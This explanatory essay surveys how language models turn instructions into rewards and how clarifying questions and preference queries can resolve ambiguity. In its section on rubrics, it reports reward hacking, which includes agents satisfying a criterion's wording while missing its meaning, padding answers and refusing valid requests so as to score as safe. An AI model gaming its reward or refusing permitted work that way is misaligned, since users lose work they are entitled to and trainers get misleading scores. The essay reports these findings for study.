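# Asking clarifying questions before generating a reward from an underspecified instruction

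## How an instruction becomes a reward, and what it can leave open

A language model can turn a user's plain-language instruction into a reward, which is a rule for scoring another AI system's behaviour. A training procedure then adjusts that system until its behaviour scores well. If the instruction allows more than one scoring rule, the model may pick one the user did not intend, and training will optimise for it anyway. One proposed safeguard is for the model to ask the user a clarifying question before it writes the rule.

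The scoring rule comes from reinforcement learning, which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes as a framework for agents that "learn to maximize a scalar reward from experience". The agent is the program in training, for instance software that steers a robot or a language model that answers questions. The reward is the number it receives for what it does. The agent makes many attempts, and each one, from start to finish, is called a trajectory. Over these attempts, a training algorithm makes the actions that brought high rewards more frequent, and the agent ends up with a policy, a rule for choosing its next action in each situation. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the user wants.

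Writing a reward by hand takes expertise and a lot of trial and error, which makes language an appealing alternative. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that people should describe the behaviour they want in words and let a model write the scoring code.

### Three forms of generated reward

The most literal way to turn an instruction into a reward is to write it as program code. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a compact Python description of a simulated robot and its surroundings, some helper functions and a short instruction, and GPT-4 wrote a function that returns a numerical reward at every time step. For "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters", one such function subtracts 0.4 times the distance between gripper and cube, adds a bonus when the gripper holds the cube, subtracts 0.4 times the cube's distance from the goal height, and subtracts a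 little for large movements. The instruction specified the height but none of the weights, so GPT-4 chose them. A standard algorithm then trained the robot on this reward. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on rewards that experts had tuned by hand, or better.

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) divides the labour in a similar way. It tells the model that a programmer has already specified the task reward, and asks it for an additional function that captures the user's preference.

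A language model can also judge the agent's behaviour directly instead of writing reward code. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a prompt with four parts: a description of the task, the user's account of what they want (a phrase or a few labelled examples), a record of what the agent had just done, and a question about whether the behaviour fits the account. A yes became a reward of 1 and a no became 0. In one test, an agent named Alice bargained with a partner over books, hats and balls, and GPT-3 judged whether Alice had negotiated in a "versatile" style. To have a true reward to check GPT-3 against, the researchers defined versatile as never making the same proposal twice, and they showed the model three examples without the definition. Yet in their introduction, the person who wants a versatile negotiator is a new hire hoping for a good relationship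 with the company. The word covers both ideas, but an agent could vary every offer and still be unpleasant to deal with.

A rubric falls between code and free judgement. It is a written list of weighted criteria, each of which a judge model marks as met or unmet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives desired properties positive weights and faults negative ones. The score is the total weight of the desired properties present plus the total absolute weight of the faults avoided, divided by the sum of all the absolute weights, so it lies between 0 and 1. For example, a rubric for a question about blood in pregnancy might assign 3 to stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, 1 to advising the reader to see a doctor, and −2 to a false claim about dosage. An answer with the plasma fact, no advice and no false claim would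 earn (3 + 0 + 2) / 6, or about 0.83.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a mathematics problem with a known answer as the simplest case, a rubric with one criterion. Rubrics matter more where no such check exists, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys their spread into those domains. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the researchers had a model extract a rubric, in the form of a checklist, from each instruction and used it as the training signal. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find that commercial developers also use rubric-like criteria, as described in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though those reports often document the practice only in part.

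### Misspecification and its cost

Whatever its form, a generated reward can score highly something the user does not want. That difference between the two is reward misspecification. Its cost is a separate quantity, regret, which compares two behaviours by the user's true reward:

regret = true reward of the best possible behaviour − true reward of the behaviour that the generated reward produces

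Experiments by Kwon and colleagues show why the distinction is needed. In a set of simple two-player games, GPT-3 had to identify which of four outcomes met an objective such as equal payoffs. Its labelling accuracy averaged only 0.61, but agents trained on those labels reached an accuracy of 0.88 by the true reward, compared with 1.0 for agents trained on the true reward. An agent needs to find only one good outcome, so a reward that overlooks a second one is misspecified without lowering the agent's accuracy. In the bargaining task, the corresponding figures were 0.80 and 0.84. The loss was small on average but varied widely across negotiating styles.

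The researchers could calculate those numbers because they wrote the true reward themselves. A real user's true reward isn't written down, so regret has to be estimated from complaints, ratings or choices. The loss also may not be small. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which also scores generated rewards against a known one, reports settings in which a model prompted directly for a reward produced one that aligned poorly with the target. Having the model compare behaviours and learning a reward from its comparisons usually did better, but required many more calls to the model.

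### What the words leave undetermined

A simple formula makes the gap between an instruction and a reward visible. Describe each trajectory by a list of measurable features, φ, such as distance travelled or number of collisions. Give each feature a weight, collected in a list w, that expresses how much the user wants it (positive) or wants to avoid it (negative). The reward is the weighted sum:

R(trajectory) = w · φ(trajectory) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

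*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) uses this linear form for single actions and treats w as a teacher's preferences, which the learner has to infer from the teacher's remarks. Summing over the steps extends the form to a whole trajectory. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) gives the example that green mushrooms tend to be tasty. Someone who hears this can put a positive weight on green but has learned nothing about the weight on spots.

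*The End of Reward Engineering* presents "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions" as more expressive than any scalar function, but the sentence doesn't specify how much a collision should count against efficiency. Suppose one robot team makes ten deliveries an hour with one collision, and another makes seven with none. If a collision cancels two deliveries, the first team wins 8 to 7. If it cancels five, the second wins 7 to 5. If "without" means an outright ban, no number of deliveries makes up for a collision. The instruction fixes the sign of both weights but leaves their ratio open, and that ratio determines which team the training will produce. The person or model writing the reward code has to choose it. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) makes the general point when it describes the language people use with agents as "a partial or ambiguous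 mix of instructions and reward descriptions".

An instruction is ambiguous when its words allow two or more reasonable readings, and partial when it omits a requirement. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives an example of a partial instruction, telling a robot "Stay away" without saying what to stay away from. The candidates (the table, a laptop, a person) depend on what is in the room. Similarly, a user who asks a robot to open the cabinet in Xie and colleagues' work may not think to mention pulling the handle, and the robot could instead pry the door open at its edge, with more risk of damage. The distinction is not always sharp, but it matters in practice because a model can often list the readings of an ambiguous phrase from its knowledge of the language, whereas it must first notice that something is missing from a partial instruction.

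A reward can also be wrong when the instruction is clear. When Xie and colleagues checked 100 generated functions by hand for each of two prompting methods, 87 and 90 ran correctly. The rest referred to attributes that did not exist, used the wrong object's attributes, imported the wrong package function or contained errors of syntax or array shape. Running the code and returning the error messages to GPT-4 reduced the failure rate from about 10% to nearly zero. This check does not catch every defect. For a stacking task, the instruction stated that the gripper must no longer hold the cube at the end. One generated reward gave credit for grasping and for nearness to the target, but for letting go only in the final bonus. The trained robot stacked the cube and did not let go. Asking the user a clarifying question would not have helped, because the instruction already included this requirement.

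In one example, they treat "clean up the desk" and an instruction to put the items in the drawer below as the same intent, with the longer version only easier to learn from. That is true for a user who wants everything in the drawer, but if the user wants the papers in a neat pile, "clean up the desk" leaves out where the items should go.

### The Ant that lies down

Xie and colleagues also provide a small, clear example of ambiguity. They used the instruction "control the Ant to lie down" for the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The instruction doesn't specify whether the Ant should lie on its belly or its back, and its body permits both.

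To see what follows, take three features, each averaged over a trajectory. Lowness, l, runs from 0 when the Ant stands to 1 when its torso rests on the floor. Stillness, q, runs from 0 to 1. Orientation, u, is +1 when the torso is the right way up and −1 when it is upside down. The instruction supports a large positive weight on l and, more loosely, a positive weight on q. It leaves even the sign of the weight on u open. Two candidate rewards are then:

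R_belly = 3l + q + u, with w = (3, 1, +1)

R_back = 3l + q − u, with w = (3, 1, −1)

If a model fails to detect the choice, it might write a third reward, R_none = 3l + q, which ignores orientation. The scores for three steady behaviours are as follows.

| Behaviour | R_belly | R_back | R_none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies still on its belly | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Lies still on its back | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Stands still | 2 | 0 | 1 |

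Training on R_belly favours an Ant that folds its legs and sinks to the floor. Training on R_back favours one that rolls over, because an Ant already on its belly can still gain 2 points by turning. If the user wanted the Ant on its belly and the model wrote R_back, the regret is 5 − 3 = 2, which a two-word answer to a clarifying question would have prevented. Training on R_none is less predictable because both ways of lying down score 4, so whether the user gets the right one depends on the starting pose, the physics and chance in the training run.

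The original experiment shows how easily a success rate can miss such an error, because the rate depends on how the evaluator interprets the instruction. The researchers watched videos of 100 attempts by the Ant to lie down and counted 98% as successes. They also use this task as their example of a first result that did not satisfy the user, who corrected it with a comment after training.

### Meeting the wording and missing the meaning

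The Ant's problem also affects direct judges and rubrics. A judge model with the criterion "the robot is lying down" could correctly output "yes" for both poses. Training makes this gap more serious because the algorithm searches for any behaviour that passes, including behaviour no reasonable user would accept. Shan and Shao call this linguistic reward hacking, where the agent satisfies the literal wording of a criterion but violates its intended meaning. They distinguish it from numerical reward hacking, which manipulates the size of the score. The checklist researchers saw an early instance when models they trained to complete checklists sometimes produced a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself.

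Shan and Shao trace the problem to ambiguous and underspecified criteria. The meaning of a word such as "helpful" depends on context that the judge may not have. They cite work in which rubric scores agreed only moderately with human consensus (a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4), even when the criterion came with descriptions of each performance level. Criteria also tend to name what to evaluate but not how, which leaves the boundary between pass and fail vague. An agent under pressure to score well ends up exploiting this vagueness. It may pad an answer until it counts as complete, refuse valid requests to count as safe, or repeat the rubric's keywords without doing the work they describe. Shan and Shao present this account as a synthesis of the literature and do not claim to have established it experimentally.

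The best evidence on the effect of a rubric's omissions comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who separated them from the judge's mistakes. When they trained with a weak judge in the medical domain, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger reference judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A better judge removed most of these mistakes but not the omissions. After medical training under the strong judge, frontier models applying the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric weight in their sample rewarded the presence of something, and under 9% rewarded verified correctness or leaving something out. They acknowledge that the link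 between this imbalance and the worse answers is a correlation.

Still, a designer in their case could add the missing criteria without asking anyone, because almost every user wants medical answers that are accurate and free of padding. With the Ant, two users may want opposite things, and the designer can't work out what a particular user wants by writing the rubric more carefully.

### Four responses

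A designer who suspects that an instruction is underspecified has four options. The system can ask the user in words, before it writes any reward, whether the Ant should lie on its belly or its back. It can offer a choice, such as two short clips of the Ant lying down, and let the user pick one. It can infer the intent from other evidence without asking. *Masked IRL*, for example, uses a language model to compare a human demonstration with the shortest path. When the demonstrated path bends around the table, the model completes "Stay away" with "from the table". Or the system can write a reward based on its best guess, train on it, and correct it once the user has seen how the Ant lies down.

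## The case for asking the user in words before the reward is written

Asking in words is the most direct of these options. Users know what they want but rarely list all of it unprompted. A language model's training text doesn't specify what a particular user wants, but it covers enough ordinary requests for the model to guess what people tend to leave out and ask about it.

There is decent evidence that users leave things out. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), participants described their preferences for a task in a short paragraph and then judged concrete test cases. One participant wrote "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in .edu. People also overestimated how much they had covered. Participants describing the articles they like to read rated their paragraph's coverage at 5.3 on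 average on a seven-point scale before seeing the test cases, and 3.9 afterwards. For a task on moral judgement, the average rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

Training then magnifies the effect of whatever the user left out. When a chatbot misreads a request, the user gets one bad answer and can object, but a reward based on a misreading affects every update of a training run, and the user may see the result only at the end. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a paper on writing rubrics for training, gives the example of a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric that takes the request literally would reward lists of beginner vocabulary, and training on it would teach the model to favour surface wording over context in general. Answering a short question takes the user some effort, but that seems small compared with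 the effect of training on the wrong reward.

The email participant also exposes a weakness in the argument. If a model had asked which endings a valid address may have, that person would probably have given the same wrong rule. A question helps only if it brings out something the user would not have said anyway, so the benefit of asking depends largely on what the model asks.

### Generative active task elicitation

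Li and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model receives a description of the domain and the conversation so far, and writes the next question. When the time is up, the model receives a second prompt with the whole transcript and a new case, and estimates the probability that this user would say yes to it.

The study tested three kinds of question. Open questions, such as what hobbies the user enjoys and why, cover the most ground but take more thought to answer. Yes/no questions are narrower ("Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"). In the third kind, the model generates an edge case for the user to judge, such as whether a form should accept "user.name+alias@example.co.uk". Edge cases are the best remedy for the .edu problem because the user reacts to an actual address instead of formulating a rule. Users could answer all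 three kinds at whatever length they liked. One participant, asked whether to allow subdomains and special characters, accepted subdomains and the underscore but rejected the plus sign, a distinction that a yes or no would not have conveyed.

The goal is to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over users:

α × (cost to the user) + β × (disagreement between the user's judgements and the model's predictions)

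The constants α and β set the relative weights of effort and accuracy in this sum. Li and colleagues held effort roughly fixed by giving everyone five minutes, then compared how well each method predicted the user's judgements, rather than optimising the sum directly.

The preregistered experiment had 388 participants and three domains, chosen because no single answer is correct for everyone. GPT-4 had to predict which online articles a person would want to read, when they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings they would accept as email addresses. It also wrote the questions. One comparison group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering them. For articles, two more groups labelled existing examples, either drawn at random or picked to cover varied topics. Everyone then judged a set of unseen cases. The score was the probability GPT-4 had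 given to the person's actual answer, so a prediction of 0.8 for yes scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

GATE beat user-written prompts in 6 of 10 settings on the final score, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also accounts for how quickly it learned. Yes/no questions did better than user-written prompts in every setting. For articles, GATE also significantly outperformed both ways of labelling examples, and open questions did particularly well. In the email domain, user-written prompts made the predictions slightly worse than no information did, perhaps because of noise or mistaken rules like the one about .com.

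Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to judge edge cases or answer yes or no. The questions did not seem to change what people wanted, since participants who had talked to the model judged the test cases much as those who had written a prompt did.

These gains are moderate, and the groups were small, with 19 to 31 people per method in each domain. The advantage over the other methods was statistically significant for articles and email addresses but not for moral reasoning. The gains were smaller and noisier on a second metric, which ignores how confident the predictions were. I trust the direction of the yes/no result more than the size of any single difference.

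GATE's predictor is also close to being a reward. It returns the probability that a user would approve of something, much like the judge that Kwon and colleagues used to score negotiators. But Li and colleagues did not train anything against it. They tested it on ordinary articles and addresses, whereas a training algorithm would search for cases that the predictor overrates, and a predictor based on a five-minute transcript has many of those.

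### Asking only when the model is unsure

GATE asks everyone. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, developed a method for robots, PLGA for short, that first looks for a sign that the instruction is incomplete and then asks only if the model cannot explain it. The sign comes from demonstrations. Suppose an operator steers a robot through the task "throw away the can". With a shirt on the floor, the operator takes the straight path to the bin. With a drill on the floor, the operator goes around it. The instruction mentions neither object. PLGA then works as follows:

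1. It compares pairs of demonstrations. If the two paths differ by more than a set distance, and the instruction alone picks out the same relevant features in both scenes, then some unstated preference probably caused the difference.
2. It gives GPT-4 the instruction and a description of both scenes, and asks for hidden preferences that could explain the change, each with a probability. "Avoid electronics" might be one.
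3. It computes the entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one explanation dominates and high when several compete.
4. If the entropy is below 1.0, it adopts the most probable preference. Otherwise it asks the user to state the preference in words.
5. It asks GPT-4 which objects in the scene matter given that preference, blanks out the rest of the image, and trains the robot to imitate the demonstrations on the filtered images.

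Two explanations with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the robot would go ahead. Four with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.85 bits, so it would ask. The cut-off of 1.0 is somewhat arbitrary. An even choice between two preferences, like the Ant's belly and back, has an entropy of 1.0 in bits, which triggers a question, but 0.69 with natural logarithms, which does not. Peng and colleagues chose 1.0 after finding that GPT-4's entropy was higher for personal preferences, such as a favourite food, than for general ones, such as keeping away from a hot stove (p = 0.005). This is a narrow test of whether models can detect their own uncertainty.

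Peng and colleagues then ran a study with 12 participants, who each went through six short scenarios involving picking up a favourite food, choosing a dish to put food on, or sweeping while avoiding some type of object. In one condition, participants stated their preference in a sentence. In the other, they edited a list of relevant features that the model had proposed. Participants found the sentence less mentally demanding (p < 0.05) and much less effortful, rushed and frustrating (p < 0.001 for each), with no significant difference in how well they thought they had done. The researchers concede that this is unsurprising, since anyone would rather say what they want than go through a list.

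The robots trained on the stated preferences also succeeded more often than those trained without asking. This result matters most to the case for asking, but its significance test compares asking with an earlier method that ignores preferences, not with the version of PLGA that adopts the model's own best guess. The study therefore shows that knowing the preference helps, but it does not establish that asking beats guessing. Participants also stated their preferences in every scenario, so it remains unclear how well the entropy threshold picks when to ask.

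PLGA doesn't produce a reward either. It outputs a filtered view of the scene for imitation learning, in which the robot copies demonstrations and never receives a score. In the weighted sum R = w · φ, the method decides which features φ to keep, and the demonstrations have to supply the rest. For the Ant, such a filter would record that orientation matters but not which way up the user wants it. Peng and colleagues name rewards as a natural direction for future work.

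### Choosing the most informative question

Once a model has decided to ask, it can usually think of many questions, and some will narrow down the possible readings of the instruction more than others. Suppose the instruction is "clean up the desk", and the model is considering four readings, each with its own reward, and two possible questions.

| Candidate reading | The reward counts | "Should anything leave the desktop?" | "Should the robot wipe the surface?" |
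|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the desk | Items in the drawer | Yes | No |
| Sort the papers | Papers in a neat pile | No | No |
| Remove the rubbish | Rubbish in the bin | Yes | No |
| Wipe it down | Area wiped | No | Yes |

If all four readings are equally likely, the prior entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question is that figure minus the entropy that will remain on average after the answer:

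gain(q) = H(prior) − Σ P(answer) × H(posterior after that answer)

The question about leaving the desktop splits the readings two and two. Either answer leaves two equally likely readings, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The question about wiping splits them one and three. A yes, with probability 1/4, leaves one reading and no entropy, while a no, with probability 3/4, leaves three readings and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the gain is only about 0.81 bits. The model always needs two questions to identify the reading if it starts with the even split, compared with an average of 2.25 if it starts with wiping and chooses the later questions well.

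Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, derive the general rule from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that chooses the experiment expected to yield the most information. Here the experiment is a question and the outcome is the user's answer. They assume that users answer truthfully and that every solution compatible with the instruction is equally likely. Each question then divides the solutions into groups, one per answer, and for a given number of answers, the question yields the most information when the groups are equal in size. Allowing more answers can yield more information. In the desk example, "Which of these four do you want?" would yield the full 2 bits. With many candidates, though, the user would have to read a long list, and Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions with few answers that split the solutions evenly.

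The order of the two questions depends on the assumption of equal likelihood. If the model gave wiping a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6, the question about wiping would gain 1 bit and the other 0.92, so the order would reverse. Using the model's probabilities seems sensible, though they may describe the average user and miss this one. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested both equal probabilities and the model's own.

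Their method generates a set of solutions and a set of questions, works out how each solution would answer each question, and picks the question with the highest estimated gain, on the premise that models are better at producing solutions than at judging questions. It was tested on a version of Twenty Questions limited to animals and ten rounds, where the model's ranked guesses were scored from 0 (the right animal was missing) to 10 (it was first). With GPT-3.5, selecting by gain scored 6.2 when all solutions were treated as equally likely, but only 4.1 when the model's own probabilities were used. Having the model simply write a question scored 4.9. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 6.8 with equal likelihood, 6.0 with the model's own probabilities, and 5.5 when it simply wrote a question. Having GPT-4o-mini write five questions and choose the best one scored 6.6, almost as good as the full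 calculation.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also applied the method to programming tasks with vague descriptions. One task is to write a function that removes every number occurring more than once from a list, so [4, 4, 3, 5, 5] could become [4, 3, 5] or [3]. The questions were test cases for the user to confirm or reject. On HumanEval, a set of fairly simple problems, GPT-3.5 reached 85.6% accuracy with four questions selected by gain and 70.8% with four unselected ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were much closer, at 81.5% and 79.6%. They conclude that the advantage shrinks for more capable models, but their results on APPS, a harder set of problems, don't support that. There, selecting the questions raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.9% to 75.3%, the largest improvement among the four models they tested on this kind of question, and GPT-3.5's from 62.4% to 71.3%. The difficulty of the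 task may matter as much as the strength of the model.

The answers in the programming tests came from running a correct reference program, not from people, who can misunderstand a question or not know the answer. Each answer also gave the model a worked example, which can help even when the description is clear, so not all of the improvement comes from resolving ambiguity.

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, come closer to rewards because they treat a user's preferences as a reward function that the model has to infer. In their shopping tasks, one of ten similar products, such as phone cases or hair serums, has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. At each turn, GPT-4 proposes eight yes/no questions and judges which answers fit which products. The program then picks the question with the lowest expected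 remaining entropy, which is also the one with the highest expected information gain.

Over 150 tasks, this approach found the right product more often after three questions than two ordinary prompting methods did after four. It also did better under a more lenient score that gave partial credit for similar products. Ten equally likely products have an entropy of 3.3 bits, and a yes/no question can remove at most 1 bit, so it takes at least four questions to guarantee finding the target. Doing better with three questions than other methods do with four is therefore close to as efficient as possible. The user was again simulated, this time by GPT-4 with the target product in its prompt. A reward that is 1 for one product and 0 for the rest is also much easier to pin down than one in which several weights trade off.

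Calculating the gain takes many calls to a model for each question. A newer approach is to train the model to ask good questions in the first place. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, fine-tuned a model on questions that made a high-quality response more probable, where another model with access to the simulated user's preferences had written that response. After two rounds, the trained model's answers were preferable to the original model's on 72% of tasks. Three 2026 papers use reinforcement learning instead:

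- *When and What to Ask* (2026) starts from queries with information removed and a rubric listing what matters. The model loses 2.0 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that misses every item on the rubric. A question that targets at least one item earns 0.8, and one that covers them all earns 1.0.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses information gain as the reward for a separate module that watches an agent use software tools and steps in with a question when the results reveal a gap in the instruction.
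- *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also rewards informative questions. It adds a bonus for asking about ambiguous queries, and gives no such bonus for staying silent on clear ones.

Training with these methods requires the hidden intent or the missing items, which are available because the researchers construct the tasks. The methods also train models to answer queries or use tools, so someone would still have to show that the skill carries over to writing rewards.

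### Readings the model has not thought of

These calculations all rank questions by how well they separate the readings on the list, but the right reading may not be on it. Suppose the person with the messy desk wants the cables tidied away and everything else left alone. The model asks whether anything should leave the desktop and whether the robot should wipe the surface, and the person answers no to both. The only listed reading that fits both answers is "sort the papers", so the model's entropy drops to zero and it confidently writes the wrong reward. Asking has made things worse, since the model was at least uncertain before.

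Open questions can help, because the user can mention cables without being prompted. Free-form answers to closed questions also allow this to some extent, as with the participant who brought up the underscore. A model can also make its list longer and more varied. When Kobalczyk and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to produce a "diverse, and representative" set of ten animals, their measure of diversity rose from 0.46 to 0.57. None of these methods guarantees that the right reading will come up.

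Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) offer a more systematic answer in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. Their system keeps a list of candidate goals and updates their probabilities as the user talks. For each goal, it prompts a language model to play a person with that goal and measures how probable the user's actual words would be. It does the same for a person with no stated goal, which they call the "Unspecified Goal". Suppose the list contains "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and the user says "I'd like something refreshing". Those words are more probable under the Unspecified Goal than under either listed goal, so the system proposes new goals before it acts.

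The extra hypothesis does little harm. On a multiple-choice test of the inference step, it lowered a small Llama 3 model's accuracy from 94.4% to 93.2%. Its benefit is less clear. In simulated grocery shopping, a language model acting as judge rated the full system above a version that worked from the conversation without a list of goals, but human ratings showed no significant difference. In simulated household tasks, neither the language model's ratings nor the human ratings differed significantly. The full system did, however, clearly beat a version that kept the list but had a language model pick the most likely goal directly. Ma and colleagues never removed the Unspecified Goal on its own, so these comparisons can't show how often it recovers a missing reading.

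It also works only if the user says something that fits none of the candidates, so two plain noes in the desk example would not trigger it. I think a system should therefore ask at least one open question, or end a series of closed ones by reading the conclusion back to the user. Asking "So I'll sort the papers and leave everything else?" would have prompted the user to mention the cables.

### Eliciting intent before a specification

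Most of this evidence comes from old models. GATE and the shopping experiments used GPT-4 in 2023, and PLGA used it for a 2024 paper. The 2025 papers by Kobalczyk and Ma used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, all from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may ask better questions by default, in which case the calculations would add less. The finding that people overestimate their own prompts is less likely to go out of date because it is about people.

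Some 2026 work adds a step to establish intent before the specification is written. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, human rubric writers read several model responses to a prompt and restate in their own words what the user wants and why before writing the criteria. This step would catch the Spanish learner's real level, but it relies on the writer's interpretation without going back to the user.

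In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a model questions a non-expert who has requested software in a sentence, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The model breaks the request into a tree of smaller decisions and goes through them one at a time, mostly with questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options. The user can also reply "DontCare" to questions that don't concern them, or "DontKnow" to questions they don't understand. After each branch, the model summarises what it has learned and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, it writes a requirements document.

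Zhou and colleagues evaluated the documents on 37 cases modelled on real websites. They split each intended design into individual requirements and scored each document by the share it satisfied. The evaluation therefore has the form of a rubric, although they did not use the document itself as a reward.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free-form dialogue | Tree of closed questions |
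|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Surprisingly, for two of the three models, an ordinary conversation with the user produced a worse document than no conversation at all (middle column). The paper's headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini and compares the tree with that free-form dialogue. Compared with asking nothing, the tree's improvement is 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and under 4% for Claude. So the benefit of asking depended heavily on how the model asked, even with models from 2025. The gains carried over to finished products. A language model acting as judge scored websites built from the documents at 0.656 with the tree and 0.338 without questions.

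Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, at first penalizing only the share of "DontCare" replies. Its average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536, and to 0.559 when they added a reward based on the intended design. The first gain is tiny, but it required no knowledge of the right answer, only a user who could say that a question was irrelevant.

In the main comparison, DeepSeek-R1 simulated the users, with the intended design in its prompt. The researchers also hired one human non-expert, who worked through 10 cases with GPT-5. Scores rose as that person answered more questions, but the researchers had supplied the requirements. Someone with a half-formed idea of a website would also have to work out the answers.

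## The case for asking the user to choose between candidate behaviours or rewards

People often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it, as the participant in Li and colleagues' study did with the .edu address. In a preference query, the system therefore shows the user two or more options and asks which is better. The options can be behaviours, such as two clips of the Ant lying down, or candidate rewards, which the user can judge by the behaviour each produces.

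A choice also directly constrains the weights in the reward. If the owner of the delivery robots says that collisions matter a lot, the model still has to pick a number. If the owner instead prefers seven deliveries and no collision to ten deliveries and one collision, the penalty for a collision must be larger than the reward for three deliveries. Replacing the ten deliveries with twelve would test whether the penalty is larger than the reward for five. A few such choices narrow down the ratio that the instruction left open, and the owner never has to think about weights. For the Ant, a word or two would work just as well, so choices help mainly with trade-offs and with matters of style that people find hard to describe.

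People aren't consistent when asked to score behaviour. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined live feedback from 50 evaluators who watched agents play three simple games, and found that near-identical moments at different times had received very different scores. A user who compares candidates instead doesn't have to keep a scale consistent over time.

### From a choice to a reward

The usual way to learn from a choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that someone prefers option A to option B:

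P(A preferred to B) = e^(βR(A)) / (e^(βR(A)) + e^(βR(B)))

R is the user's true reward, and β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and when β is large the user almost always picks the option with the higher reward. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the user will often choose wrongly when the rewards are close and seldom when they are far apart.

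Take the Ant again, with β = 1. The reward R_belly gives 5 to lying on the belly and 3 to lying on the back, while R_back gives 3 and 5. A user who wants the Ant on its belly would therefore pick the belly clip with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³) ≈ 0.88, and a user who wants it on its back would pick that clip with probability 0.12. Suppose the model has read the instruction and gives the belly reading a prior probability of 0.7. If the user picks the belly clip, the posterior is

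(0.7 × 0.88) / (0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12) ≈ 0.95.

If the user picks the other clip, the same calculation gives 0.24. One answer is enough to overturn the model's first guess, but the formula allows some chance that the user picked the wrong clip by mistake.

### A stated reward as evidence

The same reasoning applies to a reward written out in full. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating such a reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her reward works on test maps with dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never thought about, and her reward gives it no reason to go around.

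Inverse reward design assumes that Alice chose her reward because it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

Bayes' rule then gives a probability to each possible true reward, given Alice's reward. The training maps contained no lava, so a true reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on them as one with no penalty. Alice's reward is good evidence about grass but not about lava, so the posterior remains uncertain about the lava penalty.

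The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut through one lava cell saves three steps, each worth 1 point, and the robot considers three equally likely weights for lava, −10, 0 and +5. Compared with the detour, the shortcut is worth −7, 3 or 8. The average is about 1.3, so a robot that maximises expected reward walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning on the average discards the uncertainty that the method preserved. Their robot instead maximises the reward under the worst of the sampled weights. The shortcut is then worth −7, so the robot takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes another form of caution, in which the robot favours states whose reward varies little across the samples.

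In simulated grid worlds, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. Performance was much worse when Alice's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The planning also needed careful design, because a worst case has meaning only relative to some reference. Of the references that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best.

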